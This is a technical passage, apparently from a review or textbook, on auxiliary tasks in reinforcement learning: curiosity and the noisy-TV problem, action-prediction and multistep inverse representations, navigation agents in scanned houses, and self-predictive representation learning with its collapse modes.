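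Features learned through action prediction transferred better. After training on the first level of Mario, agents with either kind of feature learned faster on a second level that looked similar. On a level with night-time colours, only the agent with action-prediction features benefited from its earlier training. Burda and colleagues treat this result as promising but not general, since it comes from two pairs of levels in one game.

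They also added intrinsic reward to the ordinary reward in some tasks with sparse rewards. In a 3D maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the goal, an agent without intrinsic reward never reached the goal, while agents with intrinsic reward usually learned to reach it every time. In Atari the effect was smaller and less consistent. The average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose from 1,783 to 2,505, but in Private Eye it fell from 5,020 to 3,037.

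### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues used the same maze to test what happens when the agent can produce unpredictable events itself. They added a television and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This "noisy TV", which researchers had long discussed as a thought experiment, drastically slowed learning with both random and action-prediction features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

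A forward model can learn that the picture will change after the agent presses the button, but not which channel will come next. Suppose there are ten equally likely channels and the encoder represents each with its own feature, which is 1 when that channel is on and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is 0.1 for every feature. The squared distance from the true vector is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, so each press gives an intrinsic reward of 0.45η, which further training can't lower. The reward for walking down a corridor falls towards zero as the corridor becomes familiar, so an agent that maximises intrinsic reward will eventually prefer to stay and change channels.

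Action prediction filtered out the white noise in Doom because the noise had nothing to do with the agent's actions. A channel that changes when the agent presses a button is different, because the change is evidence that it pressed the button. If the encoder sees one frame at a time, it can reveal the change only by giving different channels different vectors, so training it to predict actions makes it represent the very thing that distracts the agent. (Burda and colleagues used stacks of four frames, which can show a change within a single input, but their agents were still distracted.)

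Shelhamer and colleagues suggested rewarding a fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. The agent would then stop earning reward for watching the television once its forward model had learned the average channel. Pathak and colleagues also considered this, but wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure such progress.

### What the action doesn't reveal

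Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to include things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. Action prediction doesn't guarantee this. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that features can be as good as possible for predicting actions and still lack information needed for the main task.

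They call a representation sufficient if it never gives two states the same vector when the best achievable return after some action differs between them. In symbols, φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) must imply Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the action value under the best policy. A small example in the spirit of their proof has two starting rooms, A and B, and four rooms where the episode ends:

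| Start | Action | Next room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 1 | 1 |
| A | right | 2 | 0 |
| B | left | 3 | 0 |
| B | right | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the encoder gives A and B the same vector but distinguishes the other four rooms. Action prediction is still perfect, because the agent reaches rooms 1 and 3 only by going left and rooms 2 and 4 only by going right. But a policy that receives this vector has to go left with the same probability p in both A and B. If the agent starts in each of them half the time, its average return is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever p is. A policy that could tell A and B apart would always get 1. Rakelly and colleagues found the same loss of half the return in their own example.

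They also proved that adding a prediction of the current state's reward doesn't always solve the problem. In this example, neither starting room contains a reward, so predicting the current reward would not distinguish them. Predicting the next reward without knowing the action would not help either while the policy is random, because the next reward has a 50% chance of being 1 in both rooms.

An experiment tested this in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Encoders were trained on 50,000 steps of random play and frozen, and policies were then trained on their output. The paddle's movement reveals the action, so an encoder can predict actions without representing the fruit. The agent with action-prediction features learned more slowly and ended at a lower return than agents with better features, and a decoder could not recover the fruit's position accurately from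 its encoder. Adding coloured circles to the background widened the gap. Collecting the training data with an expert policy did not fix the problem. An expert's actions depend on where the fruit is, but an encoder can still infer them from the paddle's movement alone.

Two features of this experiment made failure more likely. Rakelly and colleagues limited how much information the action-prediction encoder could hold, because it could otherwise have kept the whole image. They also froze the encoder, so reward could not correct it. When an agent trains on action prediction and reward together, errors in its value estimates can force the encoder to represent the fruit, provided the agent catches some. The result therefore matters most for pre-trained encoders and for exploration before the first reward. The same failure could also affect the curiosity module, because its encoder is not trained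 on reward.

The researchers give the example of a serious failure in a self-driving car at a traffic light. The car doesn't control the light, so its features might leave out the colour, and the car might then drive through on red.

### Places that look alike to the loss

Features learned by predicting actions can also omit things the agent does control, including its own position. Suppose an agent steps left or right along a corridor of 100 positions, labelled 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Away from the ends, a step to the right always raises the label by one (with 2 going to 0), and a step to the left always lowers it by one. These three labels are enough to identify every action, so the encoder has to distinguish neighbouring positions but not distant ones.

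*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this can matter with a task called a combination lock. At every step the agent is in one of two good states, a and b, or in a bad state. From a, one secret action out of ten leads to the next a, and from b, another leads to the next b. Any other action leads to the bad state, which the agent can never leave. The full reward comes only at the end of the chain of a states. With five steps, a random sequence of actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of earning it. The observations also contain background bits that change at random.

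An exploration method that used action prediction to tell states apart failed even on a five-step lock, and its encoder had trouble distinguishing the two good states, a and b. Action prediction may not have required that distinction. From either good state, the agent can reach only the next state of the same type or the bad state. If the encoder separates a and b at one step, it therefore only needs to know whether the next state is good or bad to predict the action. But the next secret action differs between a and b, so an agent that can't tell them apart can't plan its way through the lock.

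Efroni and colleagues solved the task by predicting whole paths instead of single actions. Their algorithm, PPE, works one step at a time and always starts from the same state. It keeps one sequence of actions for each state it can reach, extends each sequence by every possible action, and follows one of the extended sequences at random. It then trains a classifier to predict from the final observation which sequence the agent followed. If two sequences lead to the same state, the classifier cannot distinguish them, and PPE deletes one. The background changes in the same way whichever sequence the agent follows, so it doesn't help the classifier distinguish them.

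PPE solved locks with up to 40 steps. PPO, a standard policy-learning method, failed at five steps, and a widely used variant that adds an intrinsic reward based on prediction error solved locks with 10 steps but not 20. Efroni and colleagues also proved that the number of episodes PPE needs grows with the square of the number of controllable states and doesn't depend directly on the number of background states. The proof assumes that the controllable part of the world behaves almost deterministically.

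### Predicting actions over longer gaps

PPE needs to return to the same starting point again and again, which is impractical for most robots. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, introduced a method, AC-State, that can learn from one continuous stream of experience. The network sees two observations that are k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took after the earlier one:

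L = −log p(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where x is an observation and k varies at random between 1 and a maximum K. An added bottleneck makes the encoder choose from a limited set of codes and favours using as few as possible.

In the corridor, an agent that starts in the middle can be three positions to the left after three steps only if its first step was left, and three positions to the right only if its first step was right. Those two positions are six apart, so they have the same label in the three-label scheme. The encoder now has to distinguish them to predict the first action.

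Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and people walking past in the background. From six hours of data (14,000 images), AC-State learned exactly one code for each position. A one-step network merged three positions across the middle of the arm's range. In another test, each image showed nine mazes, each with its own moving agent, and AC-State learned one agent's position from 3,000 samples. It also ignored random camera movements in scanned houses.

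Knowing the states made exploration much easier. Lamb and colleagues changed the maze so that a third of the available actions sent the agent back to the start. A random policy then has only about a 0.03% chance of taking 20 steps without a reset, since (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003. The random policy never reached more than a quarter of the maze, while an agent that used its learned codes to plan routes to rarely visited places covered all of it within 25,000 samples.

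Lamb and colleagues offered a proof that AC-State finds every state the agent can control, but *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that the proof has two flaws. The first is its assumption that the maximum gap K need only be as large as D, the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states farthest apart. Levine and colleagues found a world with four states and D = 3 in which K must be at least 4, and they proved that some worlds require a K on the order of D². A K of 2D² + D is always enough when the world is not periodic.

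The second gap appears in periodic worlds. On a chessboard where every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, the starting square and the number of steps determine the colour of the square it ends on. The loss therefore never compares a black square with a white one as possible destinations, so the encoder may give both the same representation, however large K is.

Levine and colleagues fixed this by adding a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. If the encoder merges two squares that lead to different places, the next code becomes unpredictable and the new loss rises. In an ordinary maze task, both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 runs. In a periodic version of the task, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs, while the method with the forward model succeeded in 19. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are unusual,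 since AC-State works with K = D if the agent can stay put in at least one state.

None of this makes the representation include the falling fruit. The fruit falls the same way wherever the paddle is, so these methods are designed to discard it as background. Lamb and colleagues say that their codes are sufficient for the best policy only if the reward doesn't depend on the background. The added forward model doesn't help, because the paddle's next position can be predicted perfectly without the fruit.

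Rakelly and colleagues studied a different kind of forward objective, which maximises how much the current features and action reveal about the next features. Features that left out the fruit would score lower on this objective, because the fruit's path is predictable. They proved that the resulting features are sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. In their game, policies trained on these features did at least as well as policies trained from images on reward alone. However, the encoder has to represent everything predictable, including a moving background, so one with limited capacity might represent the background instead of the fruit.

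Efroni and colleagues avoid the problem by using their learned states only to explore. Once PPE has found a sequence of actions that reaches each controllable state, a separate algorithm can use those sequences to collect data and learn a policy directly from the full observations. That policy can respond to the fruit even though the learned states leave it out.

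## Scanned houses: finding a given point or object

Researchers have also tried action prediction and several other auxiliary tasks on agents that navigate 3D scans of real buildings, which look far more varied than Doom or the DeepMind Lab mazes. Two papers applied such tasks to the same navigation problem, one using only unsupervised targets and the other using mostly labels from the simulator. An earlier agent had nearly solved the problem without any auxiliary task, but it needed 2.5 billion steps of experience.

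### Point-goal navigation and SPL

In point-goal navigation, the agent starts at a random place in a house it has never seen and receives the coordinates of a goal, such as 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. It has a camera and a sensor that reports its exact position and heading relative to the start, but no map. At each step it can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10°, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal.

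The houses come from Gibson, a collection of scans of real buildings, and are loaded into a simulator called Habitat. Agents usually train in 72 houses and are tested in 14 others, so memorising a floor plan doesn't help.

The success rate doesn't penalise detours, so researchers also report success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. Suppose an agent walks 10 metres to a goal 8 metres away, then 12 metres to a goal 6 metres away, and fails a third episode by stopping half a metre short. The episodes score 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 0.43, although the success rate is 67%.

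Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained agents on this task with a version of PPO that runs on many machines at once. Training lasted 2.5 billion steps, which took almost three days on 64 GPUs and would take 80 years at one step per second.

The agent in this work receives a dense reward, with a small amount at every step for shortening the walkable route to the goal and a larger amount for success. A forward step that shortens the route by 0.25 metres gives a reward of 0.24, after a time penalty of 0.01. But that single number carries little information about which parts of the image showed a wall or a doorway.

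### Three tasks without labels

Ye and colleagues tried to train such agents with less compute. They trained each agent on 40 million frames, which took about a week on one GPU. Their baseline closely followed the DD-PPO design, with a gated recurrent unit (GRU) as its memory. They added three kinds of auxiliary task, whose targets all came from the agent's own records.

The first task is action prediction. The head receives the encoder's features for two consecutive frames and the memory vector from the end of a 128-step stretch of experience, so training encourages the memory to retain what the agent did.

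The second is temporal distance. The head receives the final memory vector and two frames from the same stretch, and predicts how many steps separate the frames as a fraction of the stretch. For frames 20 and 84 in a 128-step stretch, the target is 64/128 = 0.5. Two frames can look alike because the agent barely moved or because it left and came back, so the memory has to help distinguish these cases.

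The third, action-conditional contrastive predictive coding, trains the memory to anticipate what the agent will see. Starting from the memory vector hₜ, a second GRU receives the agent's next k actions one at a time, without any images, and outputs a vector gᵢ after each one. A small classifier then receives gᵢ together with the features of a frame. If it is the frame the agent really saw i steps later, the correct answer is 1. If it comes from another time or another episode, the correct answer is 0. For one frame of each kind, the loss is

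L = −log c(gᵢ, φₜ₊ᵢ) − log(1 − c(gᵢ, φ⁻))

where c is the classifier's output, φₜ₊ᵢ are the features of the true frame and φ⁻ are those of the wrong one. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1.39. One that outputs 0.9 for the true frame and 0.2 for the wrong one has a loss of 0.33.

Suppose the agent is about to make nine left turns totalling 90°. To recognise the view that will follow, its memory has to contain something about what is on its left. The network only has to tell that view apart from others, not generate it. Wrong frames from another house may be easy to reject by wall colour, so some comparisons probably teach the network little about layout.

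Ye and colleagues trained this task with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, bringing the total to seven auxiliary tasks. The table gives averages over four runs. The area is the average SPL over training, so faster learning raises it.

| Auxiliary tasks | Area under SPL curve | Best SPL | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.545 | 71.4% |
| Temporal distance | 0.441 | 0.564 | 75.6% |
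| Action prediction | 0.458 | 0.588 | 79.8% |
| Contrastive, 1 step | 0.480 | 0.628 | 79.6% |
| Contrastive, 16 steps | 0.514 | 0.663 | 81.9% |
| All seven, one shared memory | 0.532 | 0.696 | 84.2% |
| All seven, separate memories, averaged | 0.539 | 0.696 | 85.1% |
| All seven, separate memories, attention | 0.594 | 0.707 | 85.4% |

Every task helped, and the contrastive task helped most. Action prediction raised the success rate as much as one-step contrastive prediction, but raised SPL less because the agent took less direct routes. Ye and colleagues did not tune settings such as the learning rate, so their averages are closer to what a designer could expect from a first attempt than the best-run averages from the maze experiments.

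### One memory or seven

Adding action prediction and temporal distance to the five contrastive tasks raised SPL by only 0.01 when all of them shared one GRU. Agents with several tasks on a shared memory learned slowly at first and overtook the baseline only after about 5 million frames. Ye and colleagues suspected that the tasks were competing for the same memory and, early in training, distracted the agent from its first rare successes.

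They therefore gave each task its own GRU. All seven GRUs receive the same encoder features, but each auxiliary loss trains only its own GRU and the encoder. Each GRU is about half the usual size, which keeps the total number of weights roughly the same.

The policy takes a single vector, so an attention layer combines the seven memories. It computes a vector q from the current image, gives memory i the score hᵢ·q/√7, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. The policy receives the weighted sum of the memories. If one memory scores 1 and the other six score 0, the first gets a weight of 0.31 and each of the others 0.11. In early tests, the weight shifted almost entirely to one memory within half a million frames, so Ye and colleagues added a loss term that favours spreading the weight across the memories.

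The final agent took 7 million frames to reach the SPL that the baseline reached after 40 million, which Ye and colleagues report as a 5.5-fold speedup. An agent with all seven tasks on one shared memory took 12 million frames to reach the same SPL. By the end of training the two designs were almost level, at 0.707 and 0.696, so separate memories mainly sped up early learning.

Much of the benefit seems to come through the shared encoder. In a version with only the five contrastive tasks, Ye and colleagues fixed the agent's attention on a single memory, so the other four tasks could influence the policy only by training the encoder. This agent reached an SPL of 0.698, compared with 0.695 with learned attention.

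The separate memories also didn't have stable roles. In one trained agent, blocking the memory for 8-step prediction cut SPL from 0.712 to 0.233, while blocking the one for 16-step prediction made almost no difference. When the agent decided to stop, attention went mainly to the memories for 1- and 2-step prediction in one run, but to different memories in others.

### Depth and distance from the simulator

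In *Auxiliary Tasks for Efficient Learning of Point-Goal Navigation*, Desai and Lee (2021) used the simulator's labels freely. Each of their agents had a small convolutional encoder and one GRU, and received either colour images or only depth images. Desai and Lee trained three copies of each agent for 25 million steps.

In Desai and Lee's depth task, the agent predicts a 4 × 4 grid of depth values from the centre of the view, each in one of eight bands. They use the same band boundaries as Mirowski and colleagues did in the mazes, but apply them to depth itself instead of its tenth power, so the bands distinguish near surfaces better. The prediction head receives the memory vector and the encoder's feature map, which still has its spatial layout.

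In their version of action prediction, the head receives the image before the action and the goal's relative position before and after it. In principle, the two positions are almost enough to identify the action, since a left turn shifts the goal to the right by the angle of the turn. It is therefore hard to say what the encoder learns from this task.

In the third task, the agent uses the current image and the goal's relative position to predict the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. Desai and Lee give an example with two positions, each about 6.5 metres from the goal in a straight line. The agent predicted a route of 10.2 metres from a dead end and 7.6 metres from an open area.

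This label is closely related to the reward. Each step's reward is the reduction in route length minus a small penalty, so the rewards on the way to the goal add up to the initial route length plus the success bonus, minus the penalties. Predicting route length is therefore close to predicting the undiscounted return of an agent that always takes the shortest path. The task supplies an accurate value target from the first step, whereas an ordinary value head has to learn values from the agent's behaviour.

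The table gives results after 25 million steps, with SPL as a percentage.

| Auxiliary task | SPL, colour camera | Success, colour camera | SPL, depth camera | Success, depth camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 78.0% | 70.5 | 92.1% |
| Depth | 74.7 | 86.8% | 78.8 | 90.4% |
| Action prediction | 65.5 | 81.0% | 79.4 | 92.4% |
| Route length | 66.9 | 85.6% | 83.0 | 92.6% |
| All three | 75.1 | 85.6% | 81.9 | 91.5% |

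Predicting depth raised SPL by 30 points for the agent that saw only colour. Adding the other two tasks helped earlier in training but barely raised the final SPL. The agent with a depth camera, for which the depth task is unsupervised, gained 8 points from predicting depth. The success rate of these agents hardly changed, so the tasks mainly shortened their paths.

The colour agent that predicted depth also beat an earlier agent from Habitat's developers. That agent received both colour and depth as inputs and reached an SPL of about 70 after 75 million steps. As in the mazes, depth was more useful as a target than as an extra input, although here the two agents came from different experiments.

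Desai and Lee also tested two older auxiliary tasks on the colour agent. Reward prediction in the style of UNREAL reached an SPL of 51.1. Depth prediction in the style of Mirowski and colleagues reached 64.8, but it delayed learning badly. After 5 million steps its SPL was 1.5, compared with 17.8 for the baseline. Desai and Lee say their version predicted dense depth from the encoder's flattened output, whereas the best maze agents predicted coarse depth bands from their memory, so the test probably understates the older method. They did not test pixel control.

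The auxiliary tasks helped much more when trained jointly with reinforcement learning. When Desai and Lee trained the encoder on the auxiliary tasks before starting reinforcement learning, final SPL was between 46.2 and 47.1, barely above the baseline. Shelhamer and colleagues had seen a similar pattern for action prediction in Pong.

### Supervised against unsupervised targets

In Desai and Lee's experiment, depth labels helped an agent with a colour camera more than action prediction did, with everything else equal. This doesn't show that simulator labels are better in general, because Ye and colleagues also found action prediction to be the weaker kind of unsupervised task. Neither paper compared contrastive prediction with depth prediction on the same agent.

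Comparing the final scores of 70.7 and 74.7 doesn't answer the question either, because Desai and Lee's agents used a smaller encoder, turned by 15° instead of 10°, received a success bonus of 10 instead of 2.5, and trained for 25 million steps instead of 40 million. Such choices can matter a lot. Action prediction added 4 points of SPL in one paper and 21 in the other, partly because the baselines differed by 10 points and partly because the heads received different inputs.

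Even with unsupervised targets, these agents needed privileged information, because the reward depends on the shortest route to the goal, which takes a map of the house to compute.

### Finding a named object

*Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) addresses a harder task, in which the agent is given the name of a category, such as "chair", and has to find an example within 500 steps. The DD-PPO agent that had nearly solved point-goal navigation succeeded in only 6% of these episodes, probably because it was no longer given the goal's location and had to search.

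The new agent used six auxiliary tasks, each with its own memory. Three predicted future observations: contrastive prediction over 4 steps, contrastive prediction over 16 steps, and PBL, the feature prediction method that had beaten pixel control on DeepMind Lab. Two predicted the actions taken between frames several steps apart. The last, coverage prediction, was to predict how many new cells of a 2.5-metre grid the agent would enter over the next 16 steps, which the agent could do only if it remembered where it had been. The agent also earned reward for exploring and received an image channel that labelled each pixel with its object category.

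With all six tasks, the agent found the object in 34.4% of episodes, and its SPL was 9.6%. An agent with none of the tasks, and with one large memory instead of six small ones, scored 30.4% and 6.6%. Removing coverage prediction lowered the success rate by 2.0 points, and removing either action task lowered it by less than 1 point. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so only the combined effect is clear. The contrastive tasks and PBL were not removed one at a time.

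Another input, the fraction of the image that the goal object filled, mattered much more. Without it, success fell to 20.3%. When Ye and colleagues made this number an auxiliary target instead of an input, success was 17.7%, no better than leaving it out. Lample and Chaplot found the opposite in Doom, where the enemy flag helped as a target but not as an input. In Doom, the agent had to learn to recognise enemies from raw colour. In the scanned houses, the pixel labels already marked the goal object, so the auxiliary head learned its task almost at once and then provided little training signal for the encoder. As an input, the number gave the policy a direct cue for when to stop searching and approach.

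Curiosity added little. An intrinsic reward from Pathak and colleagues' module made no significant difference to the agent's performance.

### What reward alone can learn

The DD-PPO results are the main evidence that auxiliary tasks are unnecessary for point-goal navigation. After 2.5 billion steps, Wijmans and colleagues' agent with a colour camera reached 99.1% of its goals with an SPL of 0.929. Their best agent with a depth camera had an SPL of 0.969. No auxiliary agent in the two later papers came close to these results, but those agents trained for at most 40 million frames, and some trained for a hundredth as long as DD-PPO or less. DD-PPO's best agents also had larger networks and trained in more buildings.

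The effect of longer training depended on whether the agent had a position sensor. Without the sensor, a colour agent had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion. Agents with the sensor had reached 90% of their peak performance by 100 million steps.

Reward alone can also teach an agent to build a map, as it did for the blind agents mentioned earlier. Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the map was useful by copying an agent's final memory into a second blind agent that then made the same journey. The first agent's SPL was 62.9%, and the second's was 85.0%. Without the copied memory, or with one from an untrained network, the second agent's SPL was about 13 points lower. The copied memory helped equally on the way back, so it was more than a list of past actions. These agents trained for about 2 billion steps.

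The same researchers could not show that agents with a depth camera build such maps. On one measure, a decoder did slightly better with an untrained network's memory than with a trained network's, and on another it did worse. They suggest that maps appear only when the agent has no easier way to solve the task. An agent that can see the next doorway may not need to remember it. If so, an auxiliary task could still teach it something that reward would not.

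A related task specifies the goal with a photograph instead of a coordinate. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) studied whether reward alone teaches an agent to work out where the photograph was taken relative to its own position. They found that agents from which a probe could recover this relative position more accurately tended to navigate better.

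To tell whether auxiliary tasks change what an agent learns or only how soon it learns it, comparing agents at similar success rates is more informative than comparing them after the same number of steps, when one may simply be further along. In Desai and Lee's experiments, two agents with similar success rates navigated differently. The baseline succeeded in 78.0% of episodes after 25 million steps, with 67 collisions per episode. The agent that predicted depth succeeded in 74.8% after 10 million steps, with 38 collisions per episode and an SPL 11 points higher than the baseline's.

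With enough experience, that difference must mostly disappear, since an agent with an SPL of 0.93 wastes little movement. For point-goal navigation with a position sensor, the lasting benefit of auxiliary tasks is probably faster learning. Confirming this would require training otherwise identical agents with and without the tasks until both stop improving, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Desai and Lee had the computing resources to do so.

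### How newer agents train

Large-scale reinforcement learning remains one way to build a strong navigation agent. In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for hundreds of millions of steps, with a transformer as its memory. It found the named object in 85.5% of episodes on the Chores-S benchmark.

Many newer systems instead start from large pretrained models and learn from recorded routes. According to *EffiNav* (2026), the best reported results on HM3D, a widely used test of finding objects in scanned buildings, come from a model trained on 483,000 samples collected in advance.

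Researchers still use auxiliary losses after this change. *StageVLN* (2026) describes an agent that follows written directions and learns by imitating an expert. During training, it also predicts how far it has turned since earlier views and what fraction of the expert's forward moves it has completed, and it learns to match features from a pretrained geometry network. The agent uses none of these additional parts after training. In *InsightMap* (2026), also training a similar agent to answer questions about images raised its success rate by 5.9 points. *MonoDream* (2025) trained its agent to predict panoramic and future views, in both colour and depth, and added a task based on the instructions. The agent did worst when trained without any of these tasks.

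Scarce reward can't explain those gains, because they add to imitation learning, which already supplies a correct action at every step. Newer reinforcement learning work also uses auxiliary losses. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) trained a policy that also reconstructs masked sensor readings. Together with an input marking which readings were valid, this loss made training more stable and reduced the experience the policy needed.

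## Small games: predicting observations or predicting one's own features

Several of the navigation agents learned to predict what they would see next. The designer of such an agent must choose whether it predicts the next observation itself or the features that its own encoder will compute from that observation. Small games are good for comparing the two approaches because researchers can repeat each run dozens of times and analyze simplified versions by hand.

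### Two targets for one prediction

Both tasks begin with a forward model f, which combines the encoder's output φ(oₜ) with the action aₜ. In observation reconstruction, a decoder D then turns the result into a full observation, and the loss compares it with the real one:

L_rec = ‖D(f(φ(oₜ), aₜ)) − oₜ₊₁‖²

Latent self-prediction needs no decoder. The forward model's output only has to match the vector that the encoder computes from the next observation:

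L_self = ‖f(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Reconstruction penalizes errors in every pixel, whether or not that pixel matters for the main task, which may be why it lowered the final score in Jaderberg and colleagues' mazes. Self-prediction lets the encoder discard details, but the encoder also determines the target, so it risks discarding all information.

### How self-prediction can collapse

Suppose the forward model outputs 0.6 and the encoder's feature for the next frame is 0.8, so the squared error is 0.04. If the network halves all its features, the prediction becomes 0.3, the target 0.4 and the error 0.01, although the agent has learned nothing. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every observation lets the forward model reach zero error. Action prediction prevented this collapse in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module.

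*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) gives an extreme example from agents that plan with a learned forward model. Removing the loss term that keeps features spread out cut prediction error by a factor of more than 10,000, but the agents' success rate fell from 92% to 2% on one task and from 74% to 48% on the least affected of the four. Most of these rates come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the largest drop is too big to be chance.

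The usual remedy is a stopped gradient. The update treats φ(oₜ₊₁) as a constant, as TD learning does with its target, and changes the encoder only through the prediction. This removes the part of the gradient that would reduce the loss directly by shrinking the target. Many agents also compute the target with a target network, a copy of the encoder that changes slowly or only at intervals.

A constant encoder still has zero loss under this scheme, so it is not obvious why training doesn't end there. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simplified linear network, the lengths of the features and the angles between them never change if the gradient is stopped, the forward model is always the best possible one for the current features, and the training steps are infinitely small. The features therefore cannot shrink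 to zero, and two that start out different cannot become identical.

A world with two states shows why. Each step has a 25% chance of switching the state, and the encoder has one feature, which is 1 in state A and 0.5 in state B. The expected next value of the feature is 0.875 from A and 0.625 from B. The best linear forward model multiplies the current feature by 0.95, so it predicts 0.95 from A, which is 0.075 too high, and 0.475 from B, which is 0.15 too low. The update lowers the feature in A and raises it in B in proportion to these errors. To first order, the sum of the feature's squared values changes in proportion to 2 × (1 × −0.075 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0, so the feature doesn't shrink.

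But the two values move closer together and eventually become equal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out features that vanish or merge, because a single feature that is the same in every state does neither.

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions in 100 small random environments, with two features that started at right angles to each other. The features began to align when gradients could flow into the target or when they added noise to the forward model. With ordinary step sizes, the features partly collapsed even when both conditions held.

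### SPR and two hours of Atari

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPR, the method that made self-prediction popular in this field. SPR adds a self-prediction loss to Rainbow, an improved DQN. The agent trained on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of play. The forward model predicts five steps ahead by taking each prediction as input to the next, along with the agent's actual actions. The loss depends only on the angle between the predicted and actual vectors, so shrinking them doesn't lower it.

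SPR reached a median of 41.5% of the human score, where 0% is random play, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method. The table shows the results when Schwarzer and colleagues changed one part at a time. All versions train on slightly shifted and recoloured images.

| Version | Median, % of human | Mean, % of human |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPR | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| Predicts one step ahead | 30.1 | 57.0 |
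| Matches only the current frame | 27.1 | 50.7 |
| Gradient flows into the target | 27.8 | not given |
| Squared error on unscaled vectors | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| No self-prediction loss | 34.6 | 48.0 |

The last row matters most for judging the auxiliary task. Compared with the same agent without the loss, self-prediction added 22 points to the mean and 7 to the median, the latter about half of the improvement over the earlier record. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games can determine the median. The one-step version illustrates the problem, scoring below the agent without self-prediction on one measure and above it on the other.

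The version with unscaled vectors did only slightly better than random play, so a badly designed self-prediction loss can be far worse than not using one. Other agents have since trained successfully with squared error, so the angle-based loss is not always necessary.

SPR also did not need a slowly changing target network. With altered images, it did best when the target was the current encoder's own output, with the gradient stopped. The same choice works very badly in the image-recognition method that inspired SPR. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SPR avoids this problem because its main loss also trains the encoder and discourages it from collapsing.

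### What each loss learns on its own

Features that avoid collapse aren't necessarily useful. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) worked out which features each loss favours by extending the linear model that Tang and colleagues had studied.

The environment has n states, and the encoder gives each state k numbers, with k smaller than n, so it can't keep everything. The transition matrix P lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The analysis makes several assumptions:

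- The policy never changes, so P doesn't either.
- Training samples every state equally often.
- The encoder, forward model and decoder are all linear.
- The forward model and decoder adapt much faster than the encoder.
- The features start out independent of one another.

In the simplest case, the observation is a list of n numbers, with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state.

The features learned by self-prediction depend on the eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values across the states whose expected value one step later is the current value times a constant λ, the eigenvalue. If λ is close to 1, the pattern changes slowly and is easy to predict. Voelcker and colleagues proved that the features can stop changing at any set of k eigenvectors. But if all the eigenvalues are positive real numbers, every set except the k eigenvectors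 with the largest eigenvalues is unstable, and a small disturbance makes the features drift away from it.

Reconstruction predicts the next state itself, which means reproducing the rows of P. It can't do this exactly with only k features. The k leading left singular vectors of P let a linear decoder reproduce P with the least squared error.

Self-prediction and reconstruction can learn different features even in a world with two states. Suppose an agent on a ledge has a 50% chance of falling into a pit at each step and can never climb out, and its encoder has only one feature. One eigenvector of the transition matrix is 1 in both states, with λ = 1 because a constant never changes. The other is 1 on the ledge and 0 in the pit, with λ = 0.5. Self-prediction alone converges to the constant eigenvector, so the feature has the same value in both states. Reconstruction learns the leading singular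 vector, which distinguishes the states because it is 1 in the pit and about 0.62 on the ledge.

The constant vector is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, with the largest possible eigenvalue. Self-prediction on its own therefore tends to use one of its k features to represent the constant, which carries no information, as in the two-state example.

Earlier work had shown that leading singular vectors are the best linear features when nothing is known about the reward, so Voelcker and colleagues expected reconstruction to do better when an auxiliary loss trains the encoder alone. Their model also suggests a weakness of reconstruction. Multiplying each observation by an invertible matrix leaves the self-prediction solutions equivalent but generally changes the reconstruction solutions, because reconstruction depends on how observations present the world as well as on how the world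 behaves.

### A background that is easier to predict

Both losses can go wrong when something irrelevant is highly predictable. A small example has two independent switches. One determines the reward, +1 in one position and −1 in the other, and flips with probability 0.25 at each step. The other is part of the background and flips with probability 0.025.

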